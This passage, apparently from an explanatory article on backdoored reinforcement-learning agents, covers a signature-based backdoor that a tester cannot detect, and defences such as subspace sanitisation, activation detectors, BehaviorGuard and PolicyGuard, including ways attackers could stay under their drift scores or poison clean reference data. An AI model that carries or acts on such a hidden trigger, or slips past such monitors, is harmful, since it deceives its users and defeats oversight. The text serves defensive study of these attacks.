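3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

The attacker activates the backdoor by changing those last digits by an amount too small for a person to see. To observe any difference from the original model, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

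The proof has four main assumptions. The attacker controls the model that the user receives. The tester can query the model but not look inside it, and has only realistic computing power. There must also be one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this last assumption too.

The theorem is about classifiers. The same construction should work for a policy that chooses from a list of actions, because it also maps an input to one of a few outputs, but this is an inference. A tester who can read the weights might find the signature check. The paper's result on random Fourier features holds even against such a tester, but it doesn't extend to typical RL policies.

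Such a trigger would be awkward to use against a robot, because the attacker needs a different signature for every observation and has to set exact pixel values. An attacker who can send the agent digital images may be able to do this, but one who hangs a foam shape in front of its camera can't. Adding a little random noise to each observation would also invalidate the signatures.

The theorem leaves open whether a user could notice the backdoor as it activates. At that point the attacker has supplied the trigger, so the user doesn't have to find it.

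### Watching the agent at work

Subspace sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to remove the trigger from each observation before the policy receives it. The user collects clean observations and works out the directions in which they normally vary. A matrix $P$ then projects each new observation $s$ onto those directions:

$$\tilde{s} = P s$$

Suppose a picture has four pixels and the last one is always black in normal play. If a trigger turns that pixel white, giving $(0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.4,\ 1)$, the projection returns $(0.2,\ 0.7,\ 0.4,\ 0)$. If instead a white ball often crosses that pixel in normal play, the projection treats the trigger as normal variation and keeps it. Vyas and colleagues cite later studies in which the defence failed against more sophisticated triggers.

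The projection can also remove details that the agent needs. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut a Breakout agent's score from 445 to 212, or about 52%, when the trigger was absent. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of about 6% on the same game. Both teams compared the projection with a defence of their own, and differences in set-up may explain the gap, so a user should measure the loss on their own task. Yu and colleagues also found that 1,000 episodes took about 77 minutes with the projection and about 14 minutes without it.

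A trigger that looks like part of the game may still cause unusual activity inside the network. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) presents a detector for such activity. The detector needs access to the network and clean data for comparison. It raises an alarm but doesn't correct the agent's action.

This kind of detector should work well against InfrectroRL, since the attack's switch outputs zero on clean frames and a positive number when the trigger appears. Vyas and colleagues recommend analysing neuron activity but don't report testing it against their attack. False alarms are likely to be a problem, because networks without a backdoor also contain neurons that rarely activate.

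BehaviorGuard needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. For each action $k$, the user measures the average probability $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean play. The drift score at step $t$ is then

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability. Suppose there are four actions, each with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary frame with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.75. If the trigger raises the target action to 0.94 and leaves the others at 0.02, the score is about 32.

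The score is less useful for an agent that is always certain. If the agent uses the four actions equally often and always gives its choice a probability of 1, the standard deviations are 0.43 and every frame scores exactly 2, with or without the trigger.

BehaviorGuard intervenes after five suspicious steps in a row. From then on, it replaces the agent's action half the time, using the most common action at the same point in clean runs, whatever is on the screen. This crude correction raised TrojDRL's average score with the trigger from 2.1 to 18.2 on Pong and from 33 to 518 on Breakout, without reducing performance in clean play.

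By default, however, BehaviorGuard intervenes too late to stop a four-step response like SCAB's. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low to future work. They also say the user may need to measure clean play again whenever the policy or its opponents change.

PolicyGuard analyses observations and actions together, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. The user trains the model on the suspect agent's behaviour in a clean environment. When the agent later does something unlike anything in those records, the uncertainty rises. The model normally needs a complete episode, so to assess a step immediately, PolicyGuard inserts the latest steps into stored episodes and combines the results.

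Across seven games, PolicyGuard's average AUROC was about 0.86 for both patch triggers and opponents' moves. This means it gives a random triggered step a higher score than a random normal step about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may not be enough for an agent that takes thousands of normal steps for each triggered one, since even a small false-alarm rate would produce many more false alarms than real ones.

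Guo and Huang also prove that the uncertainty about normal steps falls towards zero as the user collects more clean data. This explains why normal steps should score low, but it doesn't guarantee that triggered steps will score high.

Both monitors also need clean reference data, and a user whose only simulator is Daze would train them to treat the triggered response as normal. A robot's user could collect this data on the real machine, in a place where an attacker is unlikely to have displayed the trigger.
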